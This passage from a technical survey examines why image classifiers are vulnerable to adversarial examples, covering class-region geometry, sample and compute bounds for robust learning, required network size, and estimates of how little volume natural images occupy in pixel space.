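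| Network and data | Input values | Participation ratio, network's region | Participation ratio, natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

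For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the neighbour method gave a dimension of at least 500, compared with about 20 for natural images. For CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, the researchers used a threshold on that score. A meaningless string of letters produced a region of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom" did. All the CLIP samples looked like noise.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with lower-dimensional regions, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce dimension. The squared l2 distance from random noise to the point where the search ended rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest, compared with an average of 512 between two random images. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, with participation ratios of 140,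 133 and 80. In one with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and none of the samples looked like its class.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples arise because the network's regions fill so much of the input space that every image is close to every class. They attribute this to the dimension of those regions, which training can change, whereas other theorists attribute adversarial examples to the dimension of the data or of the input space. They call the network's difference from human perception "exponential misalignment", because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

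But the two measures do not determine the volume. If a full-dimensional region in 3,072 dimensions shrinks a thousandfold in every direction, its participation ratio stays the same, while its volume falls by a factor of 10^9216. At most one class can have a probability above 0.9 for a given image, so the regions where each of ten classes exceeds 0.9 fill, on average, at most a tenth of the pixel cube each. A region can also be close to most images while filling little space, as the theorems about small error regions show.

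The sampling method also affects the results. When a region lies close to the starting noise, the search stops after a short move and the samples are still nearly uniform noise, whose participation ratio is close to the maximum. The dimension and the distance from noise are therefore not independent measurements. Strictly, every region has the full 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to a confidently classified image leaves the confidence above 0.9. People also recognise a cat photograph with faint static on it, so the set of images they would call cats has full dimension too, and is much broader than the set of natural images used in the comparison.

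Salvatore and colleagues suggest that robustness requires regions of lower dimension, but this is not true of all data. Suppose the first value is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and the remaining values vary in only ten ways. A classifier that checks whether the first value is above one half withstands every change shorter than 0.5, yet each of its regions fills half the cube and has a participation ratio above 3,000. The study's firmest result is that ordinary networks confidently name objects in images that no person would recognise. The natural images of each class vary in few directions, so this excess is a property of the classifier rather than the data.

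### How much data and computation a robust classifier may take

Bubeck and colleagues argued that a lack of data is probably not the main obstacle. Suppose one of F candidate classifiers has a robust risk of at most δ on each class. Choosing the candidate with the lowest robust risk on a sample then gives a robust risk of at most δ + δ′ with a number of examples of about

(δ + δ′)/δ′² · log F,

up to a constant factor. With 2^3072 candidates, δ = 1% and δ′ = 4%, this is about 67,000 examples. The method may have to check every candidate, however, so the saving in data can require an impossible amount of computation. They extended the result to classes that a neural network can generate approximately. There the bound grows roughly with the number of the generator's weights times its number of layers. For a generator with 100 million weights and ten layers, that is a billion examples or more,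 which is few only in comparison with an exponential number.

They also constructed a task where computation is the obstacle. Their proof concerns statistical-query algorithms, which receive only averages of chosen functions over the data, each correct to within a small error, and have no access to individual examples. Most common training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, fit this description.

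A few of the many directions in the task are hidden. In every other direction, both classes follow the same Gaussian distribution. Along each hidden direction, the values of each class cluster around a row of points, and the points of the two classes alternate. These clustered distributions match the mean, variance and many higher moments of a Gaussian, so a query reveals almost nothing unless it happens to test the hidden directions. There are exponentially many possible choices of these directions, and each query can rule out only a small share of them.

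So far, even ordinary classification is hard. Bubeck and colleagues then added one more input value, which is 0 in one class and a small number ρ in the other. A linear classifier can now read the label from that value, and an algorithm can learn it quickly. But an attacker who may change the input by more than ρ can erase this clue, which leaves only the hidden directions. The theorem gives three results:

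- An ordinary classifier is easy to learn.
- A classifier that withstands much larger changes exists, and a number of examples proportional to the dimension is enough to identify it if computation is unlimited.
- A statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier, even if the answers are extremely precise.

Nearly all of each class lies in a set well away from the other class's set, so the existence theorem of Pal and colleagues applies, and the hard part is finding the classifier. Bubeck and colleagues' hardness theorem does not cover methods that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification, although they believe the task is hard for those too. More importantly, they designed the distribution to hide its structure. They proved no such result for natural data and called this the most important open question for their thesis.

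### How large a robust network may need to be

A robust classifier could also be too complicated for any network of practical size to represent. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) first shows that this is not a problem for a fixed training set. If N training images in two classes, each with n pixel values, lie at least 2ε apart, a ReLU network with about N·n weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, can classify all of them robustly at any radius below ε/2. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million weights.

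The network size required for robustness on new images can be exponential in n, even if the classes are separated and a flat boundary divides them. The proof places a grid of points on a flat surface through the middle of the cube, with at least 2ε between neighbours. It labels each point arbitrarily and moves it very slightly up or down according to its label. An ordinary classifier only has to check which side of the surface a point is on. But an attacker can push the points back onto the surface, so a robust classifier must store the label of nearly every grid point. A network's capacity to store arbitrary labels (its VC dimension) grows only polynomially with its number of weights. For images the size of CIFAR-10's and ε = 8/255, the grid has about 10^3612 points, and the theorem requires a network of about 10^615 weights.

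The theorem assumes that no part of the grid is too rare in the data. It applies to any type of model whose capacity grows polynomially with its size, so the result comes more from labels without a pattern than from a weakness of neural networks. The labels of photographs, however, have plenty of pattern. Li and colleagues also proved that separated classes can require exponentially large networks even for ordinary accuracy if nothing else is known about the classes. Real networks classify photographs accurately, so photographs cannot resemble that worst case.

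For data on a k-dimensional manifold, Li and colleagues replaced n with roughly k in the exponent. Their lower bound on the number of weights, for the worst labelling of suitable manifolds, is proportional to

(2ε·√(n/k))^{−k/2}.

With k = 20, n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this is only about 12, so it implies no obstacle for data as thin as photographs seem to be. The upper bound is no more informative. At half that radius, it would exceed 10^70 weights even if the exponent were exactly 20, and the theorem's exponent also includes a factor of log n. The upper bound also covers only attacks that stay on the manifold, so it omits the directions in which networks are most vulnerable, according to the work on thin data.

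### Where the predictions differ

The theorems about unavoidable adversarial examples and the thin-data argument imply different things about where adversarial examples should lie. For images from a smooth generator, Fawzi and colleagues proved that adversarial examples exist among the images it can produce. If the thin-data argument is right that uncontrolled directions are to blame, attacks should mostly leave the data and become much harder when confined to it. Data with explicit rules allow a cleaner test than photographs, because a program can check whether an altered input is still valid. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, 2021) tested this on network-intrusion and phishing data. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke the rules, and enforcing the rules raised accuracy by up to 34%.

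Leaving the region that holds the data is a common way to produce an adversarial example, but not the only way. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), attacks designed to obey their domain's rules caused misclassification rates above 95%, and about half succeeded even when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features. Gilmer and colleagues also found errors on the concentric spheres without leaving the surface that held the data.

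Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, provides another test because it gives the network labelled examples off the data, in the directions that ordinary training leaves uncontrolled. In the dimpled-manifold model, this deepens the dimples, so an attacker has to change the image more. The smallest successful attack then also has a larger component along the manifold, which would explain why attacks on robust networks often resemble the target class. Haldar and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which surrounding every image with a ball of attacked versions turns thin data into data of full dimension and closes the gap in their theorem.

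The results partly fit this prediction. On CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 8/255, ordinary networks have a robust accuracy of 0%, and the best adversarially trained network reaches about 75%. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues reported that the best defence was below 50%. Much of the weakness of ordinary networks therefore came from how people trained them, not from a limit on all classifiers. In simulations by Haldar and colleagues, weight decay and small starting weights helped only slightly and left the networks about as vulnerable off the data, so the unchanged weights in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues are at most a small part of the problem.

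The remaining 25% is harder to explain. Li and colleagues note that adversarial training can reach almost 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so it controls the directions around those images, but this control does not fully carry over to new ones. A shortage of examples is a plausible reason, since sampling a full-dimensional set takes far more data than sampling a thin one. The best current methods add images from diffusion models to the training set, and Salvatore and colleagues see the success of these methods as a sign that the network's regions move closer to the real data. Further gains in robust accuracy from more data would favour the learning view. A plateau well below ordinary accuracy would be inconclusive, because it could mean either that the classes lie too close together or that no practical algorithm can find the right boundary.

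## How small a volume natural images occupy

How far these theories apply to photographs depends on two empirical properties, concentration of measure and volume. Researchers measured concentration first, because a few tens of thousands of images are enough to test it. Volume is harder to measure because a finite set of images has zero volume, so every estimate has to assume something about the space between the samples.

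### How far errors must spread

If a classifier gets a share α of all images wrong, the share that is wrong or within ε of an error is at least

h(α, ε) = the smallest value of q(E^{+ε}) over all sets E with q(E) ≥ α,

where q is the distribution of images. For spheres, cubes and Gaussian distributions, theorems give a large lower limit on h. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), estimated it for real datasets.

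They used simple shapes because they could not search all possible sets, and a set with a complicated outline might fit the gaps between the sampled images and look much smaller than it is. For l∞ changes, they took the training images in the densest parts of the dataset, grouped them into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They adjusted the number of images in the clusters until the error region held the required share, then measured the region and its expansion on held-out images. For l2 changes, they used unions of balls.

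Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The darkest 5% of images, for example, form a half-space. An l∞ change of 8/255 shifts an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, so only images just above the threshold can enter the region. Prescott and colleagues searched for the best boundary using the directions in which the dataset varies most. Each table entry gives the share of test images in the region before and after expansion.

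| Dataset and l∞ radius | Outside of boxes | Half-space |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

The half-space method was also nearly optimal in a test where the optimum is known. For a Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, a region with half the probability must expand to cover at least 84.13% of it at ε = 1, and the method found one that expanded to 84.18%. The box method found no region that stayed below 100%.

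These figures are upper limits on h, since a better set may exist. A reviewer, on NeurIPS's review page for *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), noted that this is the useful direction. The claim that test errors make adversarial examples inevitable is a claim about every possible error region, so a single slowly expanding region, checked on new images, is enough to refute it. Another reviewer read the result for 16/255 the other way round, as proof that a classifier with a 6% error rate could not be more than 71% robust. The half-space in the last row expands to only 7.34%, which rules out that reading. It also undermines a suggestion by Mahloujifar and colleagues that a trained MNIST network with a robust risk of 10.70% was already close to the limit, which they had estimated at 8.28%. (The second reviewer doubted that MNIST could give meaningful l∞ limits at all, because rounding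 every pixel to black or white is a trivial defence.)

Concentration of measure does not force errors to spread as far as they do in trained classifiers. In 2019, a leading adversarially trained network misclassified 12.70% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 52.96% of images attacked at 8/255. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region similar in size to the network's clean errors that grew only from 14.22% to 29.21%. Even the best current network fails on about 25% of attacked images.

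The contrast with unstructured data is even clearer under l2. One CIFAR-10 region found by Mahloujifar and colleagues grew from 5.12% to 6.56% of the probability when expanded by a radius of 0.98. For uniform noise on the pixel cube, any region with 5.12% of the probability grows to at least 80% when expanded by the same radius.

A classifier whose only errors lie in such a half-space would have to label every other image correctly, and Prescott and colleagues note that it may not be learnable. The estimates, like the theorems that start from a classifier's errors, would not detect two classes that lie close together. They also imply little about volume. Photographs evidently vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, but a set that is long in a few directions can still occupy little volume if it is extremely thin in the rest.

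### Boxes around image classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure volume directly in 2026. They used three collections of colour images:

- **VegSeed** has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- **Food-30** has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
- **ResynthDB** has 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators. The task is to tell which generator made each one, so this collection is not one of natural images.

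They shrank every image to several sizes, so that the number of values n changed while the subject matter stayed the same.

For each class, they found the principal directions of the images and measured the range from the smallest to the largest value along each direction. These ranges are the sides of a rotated box that contains all the images. Multiplying them gives the volume, and the decay rate is

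λ = −ln(Vol)/n.

The box then fills a fraction e^{−λn} of a unit volume, so λn is the localisation exponent. The geometric mean of the sides is e^{−λ}. A rate of λ = 0.80 gives a mean side of 0.45, or 115 of the 255 brightness levels, and λ = 2.91 gives 0.054, or 14 levels.

| Image size | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, class average | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
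| VegSeed, whole dataset | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, class average | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, whole dataset | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, class average | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, whole dataset | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

The average VegSeed box fills about 10^-1067 of a unit volume at 32 by 32 pixels and 10^-34,900 at 96 by 96. The volume would shrink exponentially with n even if λ were constant. Because λ also rises, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest the decay may be faster than exponential.

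At rates this high, the impossibility theorem for the pixel cube gives no guarantee for attacks as small as those in the study. The theorem gives a guarantee only when πε² exceeds about the localisation exponent, which is λn here. This means that πγ must exceed about λ, where γ = ε²/n is the mean squared error of the attacker's change. For λ = 0.80, γ would have to be about 0.25, enough to turn any image uniform mid-grey. For λ = 2.91, it would have to be about 0.93, close to the maximum of 1, which is the error from turning a black image white. The attacks in the study had mean squared errors of around 10^-4 to 10^-6 or less.

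### What the boxes measure

The estimates of λ are much less secure than this conclusion. A VegSeed class has 300 original photographs, which vary in at most 299 directions, so the box would have zero width in every other direction and its volume would be zero. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this by using flips, rotations, crops, filters and JPEG compression to make about 100 altered versions of each photograph, giving at least 30,000 images per class. At 96 by 96, n is 27,648, so about 99% of the directions have any width only because of these alterations. The researchers present the extra images as a numerical device, not as a faithful sample of the class.

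Having barely more images than dimensions also distorts the result, because the principal directions are fitted to the sample and the thinnest ones look thinner than they are. For 30,000 independent samples from any Gaussian distribution, this effect raises λ by 0.03 at 32 by 32 and by 0.39 at 96 by 96. Using the same number of images at every size could therefore account for about 0.37 of the total rise with image size, which is 2.11 for VegSeed and 1.45 for Food-30. The distortion may be greater here, because altered copies of the same few hundred photographs are less varied than independent samples.

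To meet the definition of localisation, the box must also hold most of the class, and a box around the sampled images may not. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the box a conservative choice because it contains every sample, but they built it and measured it on the same images. If the directions had been fixed in advance, a new image would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of falling outside the range of the 30,000 samples in each direction. At 96 by 96 pixels, it would fall outside in 1.8 directions on average, and if the directions were independent, only about one new image in six would lie in the box. With directions fitted to the sample, the share would be even lower.

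The box's shape causes an error in the opposite direction, because a box has corners that the data never reach. For Gaussian data, the range of 30,000 samples is about 8.2 standard deviations, but a set with the volume of a box only 4.1 standard deviations wide can hold nearly all the probability. Using the box therefore makes λ too low by about 0.7.

None of this is enough for the impossibility theorem to give a useful guarantee. Making every side of a box ten times as long lowers λ by 2.3, which would reduce the VegSeed rate at 96 by 96 from 2.91 to about 0.6. For a mean squared error of 10^-4, the theorem gives a guarantee only if λ is below about 0.0007 at 32 by 32, and the threshold is lower for larger images. Even if the measured rates were a thousand times too high, the guarantee would still be absent or negligible.

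### Smallness that all classes share

The rates for whole datasets are nearly as high as those for single classes, so a class occupies a small volume mostly because its whole dataset does. For VegSeed the difference is 0.37 at 32 by 32 and 0.60 at 96 by 96, where the class rate is 2.91. For ResynthDB it is only 0.11 to 0.24. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the classes are localised even relative to the box around the whole dataset, and a difference of 0.60 corresponds to a factor of about 10^7200 in volume.

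Even the remaining difference comes mostly from using a single box. The 15 class boxes together have at most 15 times the volume of the largest one. At 96 by 96, the largest VegSeed box has a rate of 2.77, and multiplying its volume by 15 lowers the rate by only 0.0001. The union of the 15 boxes therefore still has a rate of about 2.77. Since it contains every image in the dataset, the single box, which has a rate of 2.31, is almost entirely empty.

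The same arithmetic applies to any dataset with a moderate number of classes. If each class fits into a set of a given volume, all K classes fit into a total of K times that volume, and at least one of the sets fills 1/K or more of their union. For images with thousands of values, a factor of K has almost no effect on λ. An exponentially small volume is therefore evidence that photographs differ from static, but not that cats are well separated from dogs. The classes might be far apart within the small region that contains photographs, or they might divide it between them, as two classes can divide a small cube.

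### Attacks on larger images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether networks become harder to fool as λ rises. They used three datasets, four image sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and four network designs, including one built on CLIP. Each design had four versions, making 192 networks in all: one trained ordinarily, one trained adversarially, and two that first clean the input, by JPEG compression or by removing noise. For each correctly classified image, a gradient attack searched for the smallest change that altered the network's answer. They recorded the mean squared error that was enough to alter the answer for 90% of these images.

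The required error was smaller for larger images. The table gives the result for the most robust network at each size, with the l2 length √(n·MSE) added in the last two columns.

| Dataset | MSE at 64 | MSE at 400 | Reduction | l2 length at 64 | l2 length at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10^-4 | 4.32 × 10^-5 | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.15 × 10^-4 | 5.66 × 10^-5 | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
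| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10^-5 | 3.28 × 10^-6 | 22-fold | 0.93 | 1.25 |

The researchers conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct in higher dimensions, even though the classes are more localised. But measured by l2 length, the same attacks became harder. An image has 39 times as many values at 400 pixels a side as at 64, so the length increases whenever the mean squared error falls by a factor of less than 39. There were exceptions on ResynthDB, where the length fell from 0.93 to 0.32 for the adversarially trained MobileNet, a small network that was the most robust at 64 pixels.

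Mean squared error reflects how visible a change is better than l2 length does, because it describes the average change per pixel. The pixel-cube theorem is stated in l2 length, and for a fixed density bound, the limit it sets on robustness does not depend on n. If networks were only as robust as that limit allows at every image size, their robustness would stay constant in l2 length and fall 39-fold in mean squared error. If the larger images only repeated the pixels of the smaller ones, the best possible robustness would stay constant in mean squared error and grow 6.25-fold in l2 length. The measured values for the most robust networks lie between these two cases.

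The networks could have been more robust, at least in mean squared error. A classifier for 256 by 256 images can average each 4 by 4 block of pixels, as in Shafahi and colleagues' proof, and pass the result to a network trained on 64 by 64 images. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared error of a change to the image, so the classifier keeps the small network's robustness by that measure, along with its lower accuracy on clean images. On VegSeed, the best 64-pixel network withstood about nine times the mean squared error of the best 256-pixel one, although the comparison is approximate because the researchers shrank the images by interpolation. Much of the fall in robustness is therefore due to how networks use fine detail, and is weak evidence about whether a robust classifier exists. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks are responsible.

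They also studied targeted attacks, which force a classifier to give a particular wrong answer. Their theorem assumes that each answer's region fills at least a fraction V₀ of the pixel cube. Expanding a region by √(ln(1/V₀)/π) is then enough for it to fill about half the cube, after which the usual argument applies. This extra distance does not depend on n, so it becomes negligible relative to the size of an attack whose mean squared error stays fixed as n grows. But the theorem relies on the same density bound that the volume estimates had made useless.

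Targeted attacks on VegSeed needed 3.8 times the mean squared error of untargeted ones at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On Food-30 the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6, but on ResynthDB it rose from 3.5 to 3.9 after an initial fall. The falling ratios fit the theorem, but the lengths of the perturbations do not. If each of the 30 classes in Food-30 filled an equal share of the cube, targeted perturbations would be longer than untargeted ones by about 1.0 at every image size, but the measured difference grew from 1.7 to 3.2.

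### Few dimensions and small volume

Many researchers expect photographs to lie near a surface of low dimension, which would make their volume tiny. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this dimension from the distances between neighbouring images. Their method works like the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, but uses k neighbours. If T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at one image is

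d = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ ln(T_k/T_j) ]^{-1},

with the sum running over j from 1 to k − 1. Pope and colleagues combined these values over many images, using between 3 and 20 neighbours. They obtained 7 to 13 for MNIST, 9 to 19 for SVHN, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values.

For pictures of dogs from an image generator with 10 free random inputs, the method gave estimates of around 10. With 128 inputs, the estimates ranged from 20 to 32, though 128 is only an upper limit on the true dimension. Adding noise in 2,560 directions to CIFAR-10 gave a clearer test, because the true dimension was then at least 2,560, yet the estimate was at most 197. Other estimators also disagreed, giving 7, 11 and 96 for CIFAR-10 without the noise. Values like 26 may therefore be far too low.

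For volume, however, the exact dimension hardly matters. Taken literally, any dimension below n makes the volume zero and λ infinite. Real images have noise and rounding, which give the surface some thickness. If the data extend over a distance of about 1 in d directions and have thickness t in the others, then

λ = (1 − d/n)·ln(1/t).

For CIFAR-10, with the thickness t equal to one brightness level, the rate λ is 5.5 for d = 26 and 5.1 for d = 260. A tenfold error in the dimension therefore changes λ by 8%, whereas a tenfold increase in t reduces it by more than 40%. Nearest-neighbour estimates cannot measure thickness at the scale of one brightness level, because even the closest photographs in a dataset are usually much further apart than that.

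Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found that the local dimension varies from one photograph to another. They define local dimension by adding noise of variance t to an image and removing it with the best possible denoiser. If photographs near the image vary in only d directions, the denoiser can remove the noise in all the others, leaving a squared error of about d·t. They used a trained network to estimate the local dimension for greyscale ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels.

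For noise variances between 10^-9 and 10^-2, the local dimension covered nearly the whole range from zero to the full 4,096, although the rounding of pixel values limits what the estimate means below about 10^-5. The dimension was low around simple pictures, such as a small object on a blank background, even at fine scales, and nearly full around densely textured images even at fairly coarse scales. The set of natural images therefore need not be thin in any direction around a textured photograph at the scale of a small attack. This limits the thin-data explanation of why networks are fragile, which assumes that most directions lead off the data.

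### From bits per pixel to volume

A model that assigns a probability density to every image provides a better way to measure volume than a box. Let S be the set of images to which the model gives a density of at least e^{λn}. The density over all images adds up to 1, so

Vol(S) ≤ e^{−λn}.

The bound holds for any correctly normalised model, though a poor model gives a weak bound because it assigns low densities to real photographs. The share of held-out photographs that lie in S shows how much of the real distribution S captures.

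Researchers usually report the quality of such models in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one pixel value. An 8-bit value takes 8 bits if every level is equally likely. A density of e^{λn} corresponds to b bits per value, with

λ = (8 − b)·ln 2.

Guth and colleagues trained a network to estimate the density itself. Diffusion models usually learn only how the log density changes from one image to a nearby one, which leaves the relative heights of separate peaks uncertain. This network also learned how the density changes as noise is added, because noise eventually merges the peaks. Its estimates averaged 4.20 bits per pixel, which gives λ = 2.6. Photographs would then fill about 10^-4670 of the pixel cube, which amounts to about 10^5180 of the 10^9860 possible greyscale images of that size.

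An average does not bound the volume of a set that holds most photographs. The average could be 4.20 bits even if half the images needed 8 bits each, and that half might then fill the whole cube. The spread therefore matters too. Across the 50,000 test images, the highest density was about 10^14,000 times the lowest. Low-density images, which are the textured photographs, still appear in the sample because there are so many more of them, and they therefore account for most of the volume.

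The bound on the volume containing 95% of photographs depends on the density that 95% of them exceed. Guth and colleagues found that the log densities closely follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long tail on the high-density side. A Gumbel curve with the reported average and range puts the 95% threshold at about 5.6 bits per pixel, or λ = 1.7. This rough calculation suggests that most photographs fit into about 10^-3000 of the pixel cube, which is extremely small but much larger than the average implies.

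The result also depends on the model's normalisation, which is only approximate, and Guth and colleagues call their values estimates, not bounds. Two networks they trained on separate sets of 100,000 images assigned nearly the same density to each image, so the values do not depend much on the training sample, although both networks could share an error. Models with exact normalisation give similar values for colour photographs of the same size. In Guth and colleagues' comparison, these values range from 3.81 bits for Glow (2018) to 2.99 for TarFlow (2024), or average rates of 2.9 to 3.5. Differences in how researchers shrink the images and convert densities to discrete probabilities can shift these figures by half a bit or more, which changes λ by at least 0.35.

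The boxes of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues gave class averages of 1.5 to 2.0 at 64 by 64 pixels. The datasets differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But the density models still imply tiny volumes, and they do not depend on a few hundred altered photographs. They also confirm that individual classes occupy small volumes. Knowing which of 1,000 classes an image belongs to can save at most 10 bits on average, out of about 17,000 for a greyscale photograph of this size.

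### The missing measurement

Existing methods could settle the question of volume. A researcher would train an exactly normalised model on one set of photographs, choose a density threshold and count how many new photographs exceed it. The threshold gives an upper bound on the volume of the region where the density exceeds it, and the count gives the share of photographs in that region. Repeating this at several image sizes would show whether λ rises with n. The evidence so far makes a large volume very unlikely, and the estimated volumes are far smaller than they need to be for robustness at the usual l2 radii.

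The existence of a robust classifier depends on a different quantity, the share γ of each class that lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. With a separate density model for each class, one could start from a new photograph of a cat and search within distance 2ε for an image whose density under the dog model is typical of dogs. If the search often succeeded, and people agreed that the images it found were dogs, γ would be large and the separation condition would fail for those sets. If it always failed, that would be better evidence of separation than the distances between sampled images, because the search would cover dog images that no dataset contains. It would not be proof, since the search might miss an image or the model might give too low a density to some real dog images.

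## Whether localisation is needed under norms other than l2

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the pixel cube, but a robust classifier might exist even if they did not. For l2 changes, the 2023 necessity theorem assumes that the data lie away from the edge of the input space. Without that assumption, robustness at small radii requires only that the data occupy a modest volume. In 2024, Pal and colleagues dropped the assumption and extended both halves of their theory to sparse attacks, which change a few values of an image by any amount.

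### Why the l2 proof fails for sparse attacks

Under l0, every image in the pixel cube is at most one changed value away from the cube's surface, because setting any single value to 1 puts the image on that surface.

The volume argument fails too. It adds a ball of radius ε to the safe region A^{−ε} and uses the ball's volume, but here the ball is the set of changes that affect at most ε values, which has zero volume. With three values and ε = 2, for example, it consists of three planes. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality then gives only Vol(A^{−ε}) ≤ Vol(A), which is obvious because the safe region lies inside A.

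### Talagrand's inequality and the l0 theorem

Pal and colleagues replaced this step with an inequality that counts changed values. For a set B in the cube, let dist(x, B) be the smallest number of values that must change to move x into B. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, proved that if the values of x are independent,

Pr[dist(x, B) ≥ k] ≤ exp(−k²/n) / Pr[x is in B].

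For uniform values, these probabilities are volumes. The proof bounds the average of e^{t·dist} by adding one value at a time.

1. Suppose the bound holds for n values, and add one more, ω. There are two ways to move x into B. One keeps ω and moves within the slice of B that has this ω. The other spends one change on ω and moves within the projection of B, which contains every setting of the first n values that belongs to B for some ω. The distance is at most the cheaper of the two.
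2. Averaging over ω leaves a problem about a single function, the size of the slice relative to the projection. In the worst case, this ratio is 1 half of the time and e^{−t} the other half. Each new value therefore multiplies the bound by at most (2 + e^t + e^{−t})/4, which is no more than e^{t²/4}.
3. After n values, the average of e^{t·dist} is at most e^{nt²/4}/Vol(B). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the distance reaches k is at most exp(nt²/4 − tk)/Vol(B). Setting t = 2k/n gives the result.

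The l0 theorem follows quickly. If a classifier has a robust risk of at most δ against changes to ε values, at least one class k has a set S with

q_k(S) ≥ 1 − δ and Vol(S) ≤ C·exp(−ε²/n), where C = 1/(1 − Vol(A))

and A is the region in which the classifier answers k. As in the l2 proof, some class has a share of at most δ that is misclassified or attackable. Those images are the ones within ε changes of the complement of A. Let S be the rest of the cube, and apply Talagrand's inequality with the complement of A as B. No margin is needed, because the expansion contains only legal images. If the K classes are equally common, the result holds for every class, with Kδ in place of δ and the largest of the constants C.

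### How little a few changed values require

Box-NN, a classifier that Pal and colleagues built from this theory, has a median certified radius of 13 pixels on MNIST. For ε = 13 and n = 784, the exponential factor is exp(−0.22), or about 0.81. At the median radius the robust risk may be as high as 50%, so the theorem shows only that half of one digit's images lie in a set that may fill 81% or more of the cube.

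The theorem adds even less than this suggests, because S always lies inside A and so already has volume at most Vol(A). The new bound is smaller than Vol(A) only when exp(−ε²/n) is less than Vol(A)·(1 − Vol(A)), which is at most 1/4. This requires changing at least 33 values on MNIST and 457 on a 224 by 224 colour image.

To force the volume down to one in a million, ε must be about 3.7√n even if C is 1, its lowest possible value. That is 104 values on MNIST and about 1,440 on the colour image. Other bounds are sharper. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues used a refined version of Talagrand's inequality to show that a class with too large a volume must contain an attackable image. Dai and Gifford bounded the fraction of digital images in the region A that are safe, counting images instead of measuring volume. The table gives the number of changes at which each bound reaches one in a million if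 A fills half the cube, so that C is 2.

| Bound | MNIST | 224 by 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | 107 | 1,480 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | 90 | 1,250 |
| Dai and Gifford | 76 | 1,020 |
| Lowest that any theorem could reach | 66 | 920 |

The last row comes from a simple classifier that answers "bright" if at least half of an image's n values are above one half, and "dark" otherwise. Changing ε of these values shifts the number above one half by at most ε. For random images this number has a standard deviation of √n/2, so the safe part of the "dark" region has a volume of about Φ(−2ε/√n).

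This classifier also shows how large two classes can be when an adversary can change only a few values. On MNIST-sized images, suppose one class is uniform on the images with at most 378 bright values and the other is uniform on those with at least 405. Together the classes fill about 35% of the cube, yet changing any 13 values cannot make the classifier err. For the colour image, with ten changes allowed, two such classes can fill 96% of the cube.

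### Inferring localisation from human vision

Pal and colleagues apply the l0 theorem to ImageNet. They argue that people can still recognise any ImageNet photograph after a few of its pixels change, so a robust classifier exists and ImageNet must be localised. They add that the parameters for the human classifier are unknown.

The inference is valid but guarantees almost no localisation. For ten changed values in a 224 by 224 colour image, the exponential factor is 0.9993. For ten whole pixels, or 30 values, it is 0.994. The bright and dark classes tolerate as many changes even though together they fill nearly the whole cube.

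The argument would have some force if people could tolerate far more changes, but their tolerance is limited. By Dai and Gifford's bound, a volume of one in a million requires people to withstand about 1,020 changed values, or 340 pixels. That is less than 1% of the picture, but enough for an attacker to add a small line drawing.

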